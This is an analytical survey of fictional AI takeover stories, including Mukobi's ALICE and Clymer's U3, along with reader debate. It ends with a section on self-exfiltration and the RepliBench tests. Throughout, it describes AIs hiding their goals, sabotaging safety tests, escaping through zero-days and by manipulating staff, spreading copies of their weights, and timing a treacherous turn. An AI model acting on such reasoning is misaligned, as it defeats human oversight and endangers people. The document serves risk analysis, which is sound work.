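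N × 2^(−k) > 1, that is, if N > 2^k.

A thousand harmful objectives would roughly cancel ten extra bits. But picking one objective out of N takes about log₂ N bits, and those bits are part of k, so a longer list of harmful objectives also increases the bits needed to specify each one. The number of harmful objectives is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Barnett gives no numbers for either side. He leans towards a harmful outcome, partly because a deceptive model would resist attempts to remove its aim, and he says he would not want to bet the future on a good outcome that was merely "more likely".

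The story ends with the AI holding a hidden aim and possibly using its answers to manipulate its trainers into changing it in still worse ways, but it never takes power. Barnett gives no timetable and doesn't describe what happens to people. He calls the story a "minimum example" containing the core of the problem. He expects reality to be messier, with several powerful systems learning at once, and doesn't think this is the most likely way for things to go wrong. He planned to write next about why his picture might be mistaken. A year earlier, Paul Christiano had treated his own *Another (outer) alignment failure story* as similarly provisional. ("Outer" alignment is the problem of training an AI towards the right objective.) He presented it as the latest in a long series of gradually improving stories and wanted to keep examining the parts that made no sense.

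### Power that people hand over

Barnett's story gives the AI a motive but no means of takeover, whereas Turchin's mostly describes the means. Hutchins posted *A plausible story about AI risk*, a four-minute read, early on 10 June 2022, and Turchin followed fifteen hours later with *Another plausible scenario of AI risk*, a one-minute read. In Turchin's plot, which the subtitle summarizes, an AI builds military infrastructure while working with humans and later defects.

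Gwern's Clippy has to steal its weapons and the computers it runs on. An AI that people trust with their defences can wait for them to build the weapons. Governments would have ordinary reasons to go along with this. If an AI designs better drones and runs factories more cheaply, a country that uses it gets stronger, and one that refuses on its own falls behind. The AI doesn't have to trick anyone into any of these steps, and nothing illegal has to happen until the end.

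Clippy finishes within about a month, but this takeover would need years to build factories, bases and fleets. During that time, people can test the system and keep control of the ammunition and fuel. They might also buy from several suppliers, so that a rebellion by one country's AI would face the others' weapons unless several AIs rebelled at once. The AI must also want to defect, and keep wanting to through years of updates and replacements, which something like Barnett's account would have to explain. The scenario is still easier to believe than an overnight break-in, since it relies on familiar arms races and needs no technical miracle.

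In *Gradual takeoff, fast failure*, Max H (2023) also describes an AI with no hostile aim. The post appeared on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Max H considers the usual worries about hard takeoff and deception correct and important, but thinks a less intelligent AI with no plans of its own might wreck the world before those worries matter.

The argument starts from LangChain, a free programming library that lets a developer feed private data into a language model and string many calls to it together. Such a chain can do things that a single call can't, and it improves whenever any of its parts does. GPT-3 could take in about 4,000 tokens (pieces of words), and GPT-4 up to 32,000, or about 50 pages. One of OpenAI's newer models was faster than an older one and cost a tenth as much per token. Outside programmers, mostly unpaid, kept improving the prompts and tools in the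 library, which one person largely maintained. Max H compares this with people, who become far more capable when given a tool than when somebody tries to make them smarter.

The next parts did not yet exist. A company might publish one model that predicts what will happen in the real world, as game-playing systems predict the next position in Go, a second that judges outcomes, and a third that proposes actions. Each would be well understood and harmless by itself. A fairly simple program could connect them, look ahead through possible actions, and pass the best ones to tools that act in the world. The combined system could do more than any well-equipped person.

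In *Gradual takeoff, fast failure*, a careless company or a lone programmer sets an AI system a difficult task. The results are useful, so the programmer gives it more tools and compute and lets it run for longer. Eventually it does something dangerous, much as a program controlling a powerful machine sometimes has a bug. Max H says that pressing Ctrl+C, the ordinary command to stop a program, would probably stop the first such systems, but some of the people running them won't want to press it or will press it too late. The system may not even need exotic components, since a model like a future "GPT-6" would probably be enough if people were careless enough.

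A simple calculation, not in the post, shows how smooth progress could lead to a sudden failure. If a chain needs 50 calls to go right, and each goes right 95% of the time, the whole chain works about 8% of the time. At 99% per call it works about 61% of the time, and at 99.9% about 95%. So an improvement of a few points per call can turn a chain that rarely works into one people rely on within one release. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that nothing in the chain catches them, so it understates how reliable the early chains could be.

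The story's weak part is that Max H never specifies the damage, and a story meant to be concrete needed an example. The argument depends on how many people run such systems. If each run has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, a million runs have about a 63% chance of causing at least one. This is a good reason to worry about widely available systems, but only if a single careless run can do catastrophic harm before anyone stops it. Ordinary bugs in powerful systems usually do limited damage, and in a gradual takeoff other people have similar systems to help them clean up. The story also isn't about a takeover in the usual sense, because no human or machine ends up in control.

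Nathan Helm-Burger, the only reader to reply, agreed and compared humanity to children playing with matches in a drought-stricken forest. But he thought AI systems that improve themselves without people were closer than the post implied. Max H answered that takeoff would probably be gradual but still too fast for researchers to learn much from, and that nobody would face the harder problem without first surviving the easier one.

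### Whether the winning plan has to be clever

These stories all leave open what an AI that did want to win would do. In *The way AGI wins could look very stupid* (2023), Christopher King disagreed with most writers, who had assumed it would do something brilliant. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work.) The post has 56 points, nearly as many as the four stories combined.

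King begins with Vinge's principle, which holds that nobody can predict exactly what a smarter agent will do, or they would be that smart themselves. People often conclude from this that a powerful AI would invent something like nanorobots, but King thinks the record of AI in games suggests otherwise. Chess programs valued the pieces much as people had since the eighteenth century, found no new openings, and played moves that looked ugly, but they still won. King also argues that if nanorobots were a good way to take over the world, some group of people would already be trying to build them, and that any plan involving DNA would soon run into regulators.

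King instead imagines a phone call that offers free mayonnaise. A few simple steps later, the person who answered is confused and in a mayonnaise cult that is breaking into a military armoury in Mexico. Nobody has tried this because it seems, and probably is, stupid. An AI that could foresee how people would react might know which stupid plan would succeed.

This is funny, and it makes the fair point that a plot can sound ridiculous and still be possible, but the reasoning behind it is shaky. People may have failed to build nanorobots because they don't know how, which isn't much evidence that an AI that does know would fail. King also argues that the AI's plan will probably look dumb because there are so many dumb-looking plans, but only the plans that would work matter. If a million silly plans each have one chance in a million of working, and a hundred sensible ones each have one chance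 in a hundred, there is about one working plan of each kind. The AI in the story also still needs superhuman skill, though in forecasting rather than planning, since foreseeing how a string of strangers will behave after a phone call about mayonnaise could well be harder than finding a zero-day.

The most popular reply, by a user called p.b., drew nearly as many points as the post and disputes its chess comparison. In p.b.'s account, early programs played ugly moves because of their limitations, and won because people could not calculate as far ahead. AlphaZero, a later system from DeepMind, plays beautiful games. If chess is any guide, p.b. expects an AI to take over with unremarkable strategies that it carries out almost perfectly and that would not look stupid.

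Others compared superhuman plans to speedruns, in which players finish a video game as fast as they can, often by bizarre exploits that would baffle a casual player. One reader objected that players find these exploits through repeated attempts on an exact copy of the game. Another preferred endgame tables, which contain the perfect move for every chess position with only a few pieces left. One win in these tables takes 262 moves, and grandmasters understand it no better than beginners do. On this view, people couldn't follow a superhuman plan well enough to call it stupid or elegant. But an AI that wants to take over the world has no complete table of human behaviour and, unlike a speedrunner, can't count on a second attempt. This favours p.b.'s dull plan, as does another commenter's point that plans which rely on manipulating a web of people are exposed to every accident that can happen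 to those people.

One commenter argued that an AI could survive failed plans because it needs to succeed only once. It could try a dozen stupid plans at the same time, such as texting everyone a promise of millions of dollars for obedience. If each plan had a 10% chance and they were independent, at least one would work about 72% of the time. But they would hardly be independent, since once one plan reached the news, people would be on guard against the others.

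Some writers doubted that AIs would plan a takeover. A commenter on Thane Ruthenis's *"Humanity vs. AGI" Will Never Look Like "Humanity vs. AGI" to Humanity* (2023) expected AIs to have banal motives and no wish to harm anyone, even if their goals didn't match ours. Human influence would shrink as AIs gained independence and legal standing and became better suited to the modern world than people. The commenter was also unsure that people should try to keep control forever. The scenario is hard to classify because a loss of control that people come to accept is not clearly a takeover.

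## Gabriel Mukobi's ALICE story (2023)

People in the ALICE story know that they are losing control, and some of them are rioting. *Scale Was All We Needed, At First* (Mukobi, 2023) opens in January 2025 in the office of Director Yarden, whose Superintelligence Defense Institute is a week old. (Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any person.) She has called in Doctor Browning to explain how an AI escaped from Google DeepMind. She has read his team's 118-page report but wants to hear it from him, and the story consists entirely of their conversation. Gwern invented a company called MoogleBook, but Mukobi uses real companies and has Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, announce the disaster.

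Mukobi, who describes himself as a technical AI governance and safety researcher, first posted the story on LessWrong on 18 December 2023. In February 2024 he put it on his blog and edited the LessWrong post to link there. The edit seems to have changed the post's date and returned it to the front page, which he thought might be a bug. A LessWrong curator then featured it and said that fiction can sharpen predictions.

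In a note at the top, Mukobi calls the story hasty and says it describes one way AGI could arrive by January 2025. He expected most of his guesses to be wrong, but found the exercise useful because it helped him imagine what could make such a short timeline possible.

### From January to December 2024

Browning begins with a new way to train language models, which OpenAI gets working in January 2024 with a system called QStar-2. DeepMind soon has its own version, MuTokenZero. Models of the GPT-4 generation already know a great deal, but nothing directs that knowledge towards a goal. The new methods add a search through possible actions, as game-playing programs do, and use it to train the model on almost any task that can be given a numerical score, even when the model sees only part of the situation. By the end of the month, both companies have agents that keep getting better, even by practising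 against themselves.

At first, OpenAI's agents do mundane work. They write marketing that gets 40% more clicks, plan people's days and trade shares better than any specialist firm. DeepMind tries using its agents for science. Bigger tasks need more data, so in April Microsoft and Google start bending their own terms of service to collect YouTube videos, personal Outlook emails, conversations with Google Home speakers and even astronomical data. Outside researchers work out how to enlarge a trained model, so developers don't have to train the next one from scratch. There is also enough computing power, which Browning expects to become a limit only around 2028.

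For a few months the companies' safety staff get some of what they want. The labs keep the agents off the open internet, rule out the most obviously harmful training tasks, such as deceiving people, and announce nothing. In June, OpenAI sets QStar-2.5 to work on AI research. Browning says "another coup attempt" followed, a reference to November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and the company reinstated him within days. The safety side loses again. Many of its members quit, and a new alignment lab called Embedded Intent appears. Those who left are vague about their reasons, but leaked memos and gossip convince the AI world that OpenAI has something powerful.

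In July a hacker group called Shadow Phoenix, probably with Russian help, breaks into OpenAI using software flaws and targeted phishing emails. It steals the weights of an earlier version of QStar-2 and many design documents. Copies soon appear on file-sharing sites, and dozens of other developers can build similar agents.

DeepMind has the most compute and gets furthest. By August it has automated about half of its AI research, and later more than 90%. By December its systems are improving dozens or perhaps hundreds of times faster than people alone could improve them. Browning treats an AI smarter than everyone who ever lived as the natural result, but Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research would not be enough to produce superintelligence.

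On 26 December, Hassabis announces that DeepMind's most advanced model escaped over the weekend by manipulating Google employees and exploiting zero-days. It is running without permission in at least seven Google data centres, and possibly elsewhere. Hundreds of DeepMind staff sign a statement of regret and ask other companies to pause. Within days, people lose millions of dollars to scams, and others receive oddly specific threats ordering them to deliver raw materials to strangers. Attacks on public infrastructure follow, and then riots. Some people join cults that worship a "digital god" and carry out its random-looking instructions, much like the recruits in King's mayonnaise plot. Investigators learn through the cults that the AI calls itself ALICE.

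The story ends without a winner. Browning does not know how ALICE works, where it is or everything it wants. The only good news, he says, is that it still needs more compute to improve itself, more money and influence, and perhaps materials for drones and robots, and that powerful institutions keep much of this locked up. He thinks ALICE may want to trade. An assistant then comes in to say that "She" has called President Biden on a secure line and has demands.

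### What Browning doesn't know

The briefing is a convenient form because a witness doesn't have to know everything. Readers could ask Gwern how the parts of HQU fit together, but Browning's ignorance of ALICE's design is part of the plot. The drawback is that the escape, on which the whole story depends, gets only one sentence, in Hassabis's announcement. The labs had kept their agents off the internet early in the year, and Mukobi never makes clear whether DeepMind later gave up that precaution or ALICE got past it. Giving it up would be a management failure, which rules could address, but if ALICE got past it, that would suggest isolation doesn't work against a capable enough model.

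In 2024, 26 December was a Thursday, so "over the weekend" means the 21st and 22nd at the latest. Either DeepMind took at least four days to notice, or it knew and kept quiet over Christmas while ALICE spread. Yarden doesn't ask which, though this should be one of the first questions from the head of a defence institute. Mukobi may also have overlooked the day of the week.

The two most dramatic events before December, the resignations and the theft, both happen at OpenAI, while ALICE comes from DeepMind. DeepMind had its own agents early in the year and did not need stolen weights, so ALICE could still exist by Christmas without the events of June and July. The resignations and the theft add rivals and remove people who might have objected, and a company in a crowded race is likely to take more risks. But Browning mentions no decision at DeepMind that competition changed, so the race is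 more a background condition than a cause of what follows.

Both break-ins work partly by fooling employees. When a commenter said the story made a case for interpretability research, which studies what goes on inside models, Mukobi replied that it showed coordination, governance and security matter more than interpretability when time is very short. The plot supports him on security, since better interpretability would not have stopped the July theft. It might have helped in December if it had let DeepMind see what its model was planning, but in the story it cannot yet detect deception in models that size.

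Browning also says little about why ALICE turned against people. He lists three worries that safety researchers had about training a model to maximise a reward, any of which could explain ALICE, but he doesn't choose one. The first is instrumental convergence, the tendency of very different goals to call for the same means, such as money and compute. The second is goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns an aim that fits its training but makes it behave wrongly in new situations. The third is mesa-optimisation, the process that gave Barnett's model its own aim of more flowers.

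Browning jokes that models of the GPT-4 generation were decent at following instructions and "not saying naughty words". One reader objected that this undersold a remarkable engineering achievement, since the models behave well in situations they weren't trained on, which a simple word filter could not do. Mukobi agreed that the phrase was unfair. The achievement matters to the plot because ALICE presumably descends from models like these. Its later training must have either overridden their good behaviour or taught ALICE to fake it, and Browning never explains which.

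### The name, the plug and the phone call

A commenter under *Scale Was All We Needed, At First* thought an AI this good at public relations would never call itself ALICE, and would choose a funny or endearing name over an ominous one. Others proposed "Jane Redding", "Samantha", or, in the opposite direction, Zeus or Athena. The objection to the name is minor and may be wrong, because the name reaches the public through the cults. ALICE may have chosen it for followers who already wanted a god, or the followers may have passed on a name it never meant for anyone else.

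Another reader asked why nobody shut ALICE down, and whether it had learned to run on ordinary data centres without specialised AI chips or the government lacked the will to shut down the right ones. One commenter answered that the state had lost its monopoly on force in many places, partly because people were acting for ALICE, and that educated helpers with perfect instructions could build makeshift power plants, perhaps from rooftop solar panels. The same commenter thought quick, decisive action could have stopped ALICE. Someone else suggested exploding nuclear weapons in space to burn out most of the world's electronics, and hoped the other nuclear powers would understand.

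The most detailed answer was that ALICE does not need data centres to keep running. Running a large model takes much less compute than training one, so ALICE could copy itself to tens or hundreds of millions of devices, and no government could find and switch off nearly all of them. On this view, the copies could start wars and manipulate governments well enough to dominate the world within weeks or months, even if ALICE never got smarter.

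Real models did become much easier to run during 2024. The programmer Willison reported in *Things we learned about LLMs in 2024* that his laptop, which could barely run a GPT-3-class model in March 2023, had since run several GPT-4-class models. He had assumed those would need a server with at least one chip costing over $40,000. One of them, Meta's Llama 3.3, has 70 billion weights, which at four bits each take up 35 of the laptop's 64 gigabytes of memory. Browning describes the models that came before ALICE as having trillions of weights, and even one trillion at four bits each would fill 500 gigabytes, the memory of about eight such laptops. ALICE would have to shrink itself a great deal or split each copy across several machines with slow connections between them. Shrinking is plausible, since Willison's laptop went from running GPT-3-class models to GPT-4-class models in under two years,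 and ALICE does research much faster than people. It would still take a while, so Browning may be right that the need for compute gives people some time.

The seven Google data centres are different because Google knows where they are. Turning them off would cut many people off from email, maps and other services, and might achieve nothing if ALICE has copies elsewhere. Browning never mentions anyone proposing a shutdown.

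Readers disagreed most about the ending. zander drax asked whether leaders would ever act forcefully and quickly enough. zander drax thought a president might destroy foreign data centres after an AI had provably done something dangerous, but that by then it would almost certainly be too late, and that it was unclear whether he would act on a suspicion. The timing makes this worse, because the briefing seems to take place in about the second week of January 2025, and in reality Biden left office on the 20th. An outgoing president would have had only days to decide, and Browning doesn't mention the election.

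One reader replied to zander drax that no such chance would arise, because an AI able to predict that people might bomb data centres or cut the power would cooperate until it could strike with overwhelming force. This strategy, called the treacherous turn, makes ALICE look foolish for escaping while it still lacks compute, money and materials. Another reader expected a warning shot, an early, failed attempt, because AIs based on language models are consistently overconfident and safeguards might catch a hostile one.

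Even a well-calibrated ALICE might have good reason to go early. Suppose an escape now would succeed with probability a, and an escape later with probability b. If q is the chance that DeepMind replaces or corrects ALICE in the meantime, going now is the better bet when

a > (1 − q) × b.

If waiting would raise ALICE's chance of success to 90% but there is an 80% chance that it will be replaced first, acting now is better whenever its current chance of success is above 18%. A high chance of replacement fits the story, because at fifty times the human pace, a month's wait would mean about four years of research on ALICE's successors. The argument fails if ALICE expects its successors to share its aims, since it could then leave the takeover to them. ALICE could therefore have a reason to hurry even before it escapes, unlike Gwern's Clippy, which hurries because somebody may already have noticed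 its escape.

The offer to trade is harder to believe. One reader doubted that ALICE would deal fairly with people and thought its call to the president might be a pretense. zander drax agreed, arguing that ALICE is playing for time because people discovered the breakout before it could defend itself, and wrote, "There is no chapter two to this story." A real bargain would require each side to trust the other, and by the time of the call ALICE has already used fraud, threats and sabotage. Another commenter noticed that ALICE calls only after Browning has finished briefing Yarden, as if it had been listening and wanted to talk to someone well informed. That fits a sincere offer better than a deceptive one, though if ALICE were only stalling, it might also prefer someone who understood enough to take the threat seriously.

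### What had happened by January 2025

OpenAI did begin losing many of its safety staff in 2024. In May the heads of its Superalignment team, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and the company dissolved the team. Leike said publicly that he had long disagreed with the company's leadership over priorities. In June Sutskever announced a new company, Safe Superintelligence. One reader quoted Browning's line about Embedded Intent and the safety staff who had left OpenAI, adding only "What the hell is going on." Another later wrote that many of the sociological predictions had come true, while the technical ones lagged behind.

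The reader was right, but the correct predictions are less surprising than they look. Mukobi posted the story a month after the fight over Altman's job, when it was reasonable to expect a further split at OpenAI. His later social predictions, such as the employees' public statement and the riots, all depend on technology that did not arrive, so they could not be tested in 2024.

Some of the technical guesses were good too. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Noam Brown, whose team invents QStar-2 in the story, helped build it. *Scaling realities*, an article published in the Interconnects newsletter after the release, concluded that scaling still worked but that bigger models might not be what products like ChatGPT needed, and called o1 one of the first attempts at "something different". This is close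 to Browning's account, in which scale provides the knowledge and a new learning method makes it useful. But o1 was far from an agent that could improve without limit at any task with a score. Mukobi was too pessimistic about interpretability. He expected one technique to reach models the size of GPT-3, but researchers had applied it to GPT-4 by June 2024.

The story underestimated how freely companies would share capable models. In its plot, it takes Russian hackers to get them into many hands. Nobody is known to have stolen OpenAI's weights in July 2024, but capable models spread anyway because companies published their weights. Meta did so with Llama 3.3, and the Chinese company Alibaba did so with its Qwen models, including the coding model on Willison's laptop.

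In reality, no lab had automated half its research by August 2024, and no model had escaped from DeepMind by Christmas. The people running the companies expected a longer wait. In a September 2024 essay, Altman wrote that superintelligence might be possible in "a few thousand days", which Lockwood, in *The Intelligence Age*, called "a bit lofty". Three thousand days is a little over eight years. In January 2025, the month of the fictional briefing, the real Hassabis said AGI was probably three to five years away. Mukobi had never thought one year was the most likely timeline. When a reader called the pace fast, he agreed and guessed that everything in the story might take about three years, which would put ALICE's escape around the end of 2026.

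## Joshua Clymer's U3 story (2025)

On 7 February 2025, the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer posted *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years*, a story that begins that same winter and follows an AI named U3 from its training to the end of human rule. In the story, a company hands its research to U3 without knowing what U3 wants. Twelve days later, Redwood Research, a group that studies how to prevent harm from AI systems that may be hostile, published Clymer's essay on this kind of handoff, *How Might We Safely Pass the Buck to AI?* *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites the essay.

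This plot summary relies on a one-paragraph abstract in Pablo Stafforini's online bibliography and short remarks by other writers, not on the story's own text. A language model wrote the abstract, so the emphasis may not be Clymer's and a detail or two could be wrong. The bibliography dates the story to 24 May 2025, but it must have come out earlier, because *02.10.25* (2025), a newsletter from the State University of New York at New Paltz, described it in the second week of February.

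### The plot

In early 2025, AI models that can operate a computer are improving faster and faster. A company uses recursive self-improvement to train a far more powerful successor, U3, which is soon doing the company's research and development. Nobody can follow U3's internal thinking, and some people worry about whether its goals match theirs, but the worries change little because competition with other companies and countries is intense. U3 develops goals its makers never intended and hides them by cooperating.

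Once superintelligent, U3 secretly takes control of the company's computer systems and sabotages the safety measures. It spreads copies of itself around the world, some to rival nations and some to independent rogue networks. It then fabricates intelligence to start a conventional war between major powers, weakening people's ability to resist.

U3 then starts a pandemic by releasing engineered pathogens that spread quickly, including mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might fail to recognise. Society collapses. U3 has already prepared hidden industrial bases and recruited people to help it, which lets it outpace what remains of the world's governments. It takes control of the Earth and keeps the few human survivors in managed environments.

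### Taking over from inside

Gwern's Clippy has to break out and then rush its plan. U3 starts from a much better position because the company wants it to write code, run experiments and improve its successors, so it can gain a great deal of access by being good at its job. A limit on outgoing traffic could have stopped Clippy, but it would do little against U3 once U3 ran the machines that enforced it.

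U3's control of the company's systems also ruins the evidence staff would use to judge it. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that U3 is hostile, and they have a test that catches a hostile system 60% of the time and never flags a safe one. A clean result should lower their estimate to about 4%. But if U3 has sabotaged the test, the result will be clean whether or not U3 is hostile, and the estimate should stay at 10%. Staff unaware of the sabotage would grow more confident that U3 was safe with every test. If they treated the tests as independent, ten clean results would lower their estimate to about one in 86,000.

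So the company's best chance comes early, while it still controls the tests, but U3 is already hiding its goals by then. This is the treacherous turn again, except that Clymer's characters have a warning: they know they can't follow U3's thinking. In early 2025, models such as OpenAI's o1 reasoned in ordinary words, which a person or another program could check for signs of a plan, though the words might not have reflected the model's real reasoning. A company that gives this up loses one of its few ways to catch a system that behaves well in every test. Unreadable thinking is poor evidence of hostility, since a safe system could be just as hard to read, but it is a reason to give U3 less power until somebody can read its thinking.

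A month after Clymer's story came out, the blogger Alvin Ånestrand described a similar sequence in *Musings on Scenario Forecasting and AI* (2025). An AI develops a desire for power during training but doesn't act on it, because it also learns which behaviour its developers dislike. It would break free if it could get away with it, possibly after gaining control of robot factories. The unsuspecting developers use it to build a superintelligence, which inherits the problem. In his view, the outcome depends on whether people learn to detect such goals inside a model in the short time between human-level AI and superintelligence. He did not claim that this scenario was especially likely, but it offers a motive for U3's patience and gives researchers something specific to work on.

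### Why the company carries on

The people around U3 see reasons for concern but go ahead anyway because of competition, which is mostly background in the ALICE story. At MoogleBook, by contrast, nobody notices a warning.

Suppose the managers believe there is a 10% chance that carrying on will end in disaster, and a 90% chance that a rival will finish an equally dangerous system if they stop. Stopping would then lower the overall risk only from 10% to 9%, and the company would certainly lose its lead. Every company in the race can make the same calculation and decide to carry on, although all of them would be safer if they stopped together.

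This works better as a description of how managers might rationalize the decision than as a justification for it. One percentage point of risk of a disaster that kills most of eight billion people is up to 80 million expected deaths, which managers would not treat as negligible in any normal business decision. The calculation also assumes that rivals will learn nothing from the company's decision. If the company published its evidence, some of them might stop too, since they would die in the same pandemic. The plot therefore needs managers who either don't believe the warnings or care much more about their own position than about everyone else's. Neither is hard to imagine, particularly if the warnings come from a few worried employees and U3 is making the company rich.

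Governments could step in, but the race affects them too. Ånestrand expected the incentives for an arms race to grow as AI became more useful to armies, and thought governments in such a race might avoid strict rules. He also thought a serious AI accident could frighten the public into demanding regulation. Accidents are on the news in the ALICE story, but U3 behaves well until it has won control, so nothing happens to frighten anyone and the pressure for regulation never builds.

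Clymer's story has a villain, U3, unlike Andrew Critch's 2021 stories. But competition makes it easier for U3 to take over, and without U3, the company's rivals would still have the same reasons to build something like it.

### The war, the bases and the helpers

Fabricated military intelligence is one of the more believable tactics in these stories. The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons it turned out not to have, even without an AI to deceive them. U3 also has copies in rival nations, so it could perhaps plant lies on both sides that seem to confirm each other.

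Keeping the war conventional looks harder than starting it, because most major powers have nuclear weapons and a losing side might use them. A nuclear exchange could wreck the power stations and factories that U3 depends on at that stage, as well as the bases it has been preparing. Clippy is much less careful to avoid a nuclear exchange.

Clymer's hidden bases and human helpers are a possible answer to PoignardAzur's question about who would keep the power stations running. How good an answer they are depends on how large the bases are and how fast they grow. If they start with a thousandth of the industry that the surviving governments still have, they must double in size about ten times to catch up, even if the governments rebuild nothing. That takes a decade at one doubling a year, or about ten months at one a month. The world economy, growing at 3% a year, takes about 23 years to double,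 so either U3 has to grow far faster than any human economy has, or the pandemic has to leave the governments almost helpless for a long time. Both could be true in the story, and a superintelligence might well build factories faster than people do. But U3 must also keep the bases hidden while it builds them, and big industrial sites need electricity, deliveries and workers, all of which leave traces.

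U3's human workers are the most interesting part of the story. Clippy mostly tricks or kills people, and ALICE relies on cults. U3 recruits collaborators and still needs them after the collapse, which makes its victory more believable. It also gives people some power over the outcome, because a helper can refuse, make mistakes or talk to a journalist. Recruiting might be easy once society has broken down, since U3 could offer food and working machinery. Before the collapse, the workers would be the people most likely to expose U3, unless they didn't know who they were working for. Alexey Turchin's scenario avoids this risk because people openly build military infrastructure with the AI and think it is on their side.

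U3 leaves a few survivors, so the disaster is not extinction, but U3's victory is still complete because the survivors have no say in what happens to them. Someone who thinks killing everyone would be very difficult could still find the story believable, since U3 only has to reduce the population to a number it can manage.

### How readers received it

Clymer's story is listed first on LessWrong's page for concrete stories about AI risk, and it has the highest score and the most comments of anything there. It drew 142 comments, compared with 120 for Gwern's story and 35 for Mukobi's. Its score is higher than Gwern's even though Gwern's story was posted nearly three years earlier, but the comparison is rough because the number of people voting on the site changes over time. By the site's estimate, Clymer's story takes 29 minutes to read, more than three times as long as Mukobi's. The LessWrong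 post links to a version on X, so some of the story's readers probably never saw the forum.

Ånestrand was the story's clearest supporter in print. He recommended it and the ALICE story as "two brilliant stories" about very short timelines to superintelligence, though in the same essay he was sceptical about what such stories can do. He thought that a scenario meant to predict the future should follow the rules of probability and shouldn't read like fiction. He complained that in some scenarios, which he did not name, he couldn't tell the well-supported parts from the wild guesses. He also thought that a specific scenario, good or bad, was easy to refute, so arguments over single stories went nowhere. He preferred to ask what share of all possible scenarios end well.

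Some of Ånestrand's estimates are relevant to U3's copies in rogue networks. He gave a 70% chance that AI systems would copy themselves from one cloud computer to another without human help at some point before 2030. He was unsure what would follow. Such systems might hardly matter, because they would struggle to earn money and would avoid attention so that nobody shut them down, or they might cause trillions of dollars in damage. The copies in Clymer's story belong to a superintelligence that already has a plan, so even if Ånestrand's 70% is right, it supports only the first and easier part of what U3 does.

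The SUNY New Paltz newsletter described the story more cautiously, as an AI researcher's idea of a possible worst case, unlikely but "not pure fantasy". That is a fairer label than "plausible", which appeared in the machine-written abstract and shouldn't count as anybody's endorsement. The story had reached a general university audience within about a week, though the newsletter put it at the end of a long list, after short items on subjects such as Snap's new image generator and the ban on DeepSeek in several countries.

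Published criticism that names the U3 story appears to be scarce. One likely reason is that *AI 2027* came out two months later. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and their colleagues presented it as their best guess about the next five years, which invites criticism more openly than a short story does. In their scenario, superhuman AI arrives by 2027 and leads by 2030 to either something like utopia or the destruction of humanity. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, mentions a large volume of earlier responses in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He doubts the step in which the AI wipes people out with biological weapons. He wasn't writing about Clymer, but the same doubt applies to U3's pandemic.

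In a May 2025 LessWrong post, Andrew Dickson objected that scenarios like *AI 2027* leave out open-source AI. The objection matters for the U3 story too. If many groups had capable models of their own, U3 would have to deceive or get ahead of all of them, and some could use their models to look for forged intelligence or strange activity on their networks. U3 would need to be so far ahead that none of this helped, which might happen if it improves itself as fast as the story describes.

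Redwood Research published Clymer's story, but its 2026 *AI Futurism Reading List* does not include it among the nine readings on how hostile AI might take over. The list does include *AI 2027* and two pieces by Paul Christiano. Its compiler chose ideas that people at Redwood regularly use and kept each week's reading under eight hours. *AI 2027* alone takes three hours, and the compiler may have felt that one detailed takeover scenario was enough.

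## Hacking and self-exfiltration in the stories and in real systems

Clippy, ALICE and U3 all gain power by breaking into computers, but the break-ins and the copies that follow play a different role in each plot.

| | Clippy | ALICE | U3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it gains control | Breaks into an outside website and sends its weights there | Manipulates Google employees and uses zero-days | Takes over its maker's systems while doing the company's research |
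| Whether anyone notices | Nobody at MoogleBook; a few outsiders after about five days | DeepMind, which announces the escape on 26 December | Some people doubt its goals, but its control stays secret |
| What copying brings | Safety from deletion, and the compute to train a successor | A presence in at least seven data centres | A presence in rival countries and rogue networks |
| If the break-in failed | The story would end on the first night | DeepMind would still have ALICE, and soon a stronger model | The company could still test and correct U3 |

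Better security would help MoogleBook the most. Even the successful escape leaves a trace, an oddly long episode with a score of zero from a system that almost never fails. Gwern remarks in *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* that an auditor, had there been one, would have found this surprising. Stopping ALICE would gain less time, because DeepMind's models are improving so quickly that a better one would test the same defences within weeks. In Clymer's story, U3 would still run its company even without copies abroad, though it would have more trouble starting a war.

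Clippy needs its copies most, because it starts with only one. By Sunday Gwern calls it "de facto immortal", since old computer worms never quite disappear from the Internet. If defenders had to find each copy separately, and could find and wipe each one with 99% reliability, their chance of getting all of 1,000 copies would be 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000. But Clippy's copies run related software and got in through the same Linux flaw, so one good way of recognising them would expose most of them together. A copy that survives on one forgotten machine is also too slow to do much without the others.

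### Acting outside, copying the weights, and surviving

Escape has three parts, which the stories treat as one event, and an AI could manage one without managing the next. The first is reaching systems outside its test environment that its developers meant to keep it away from. The second is copying its weights to a machine they don't control. The third is continuing to run there, which takes money, compute and a place to hide.

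An AI agent can act on the wider Internet more easily than it can copy out its own weights, because companies usually run its model and its tools in separate places. An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a browser or a command line, by a program that passes messages between them. The model runs on the company's AI chips, while the tools usually run in a walled-off environment called a sandbox. If an agent gets past the sandbox, its model still runs on the company's chips, and the company can end the episode by stopping the model. Gwern assumes in the story that HQU can send out its own weights from a web-browsing task.

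In April 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published RepliBench, a set of tests that divides the problem in a similar way. It covers getting resources such as money and compute, obtaining model weights, installing them on new machines, and keeping them running there. The best of the five models tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 of the 20 when only the hardest version of each was counted.

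Ten tries is generous, since a model that succeeds on only 7% of tries will succeed at least once in ten about 52% of the time (1 − 0.93^10 ≈ 0.52). That is a fair way to test whether a model has a skill at all, but an escaping AI may get only one attempt, because a failed one can alert the people guarding it.

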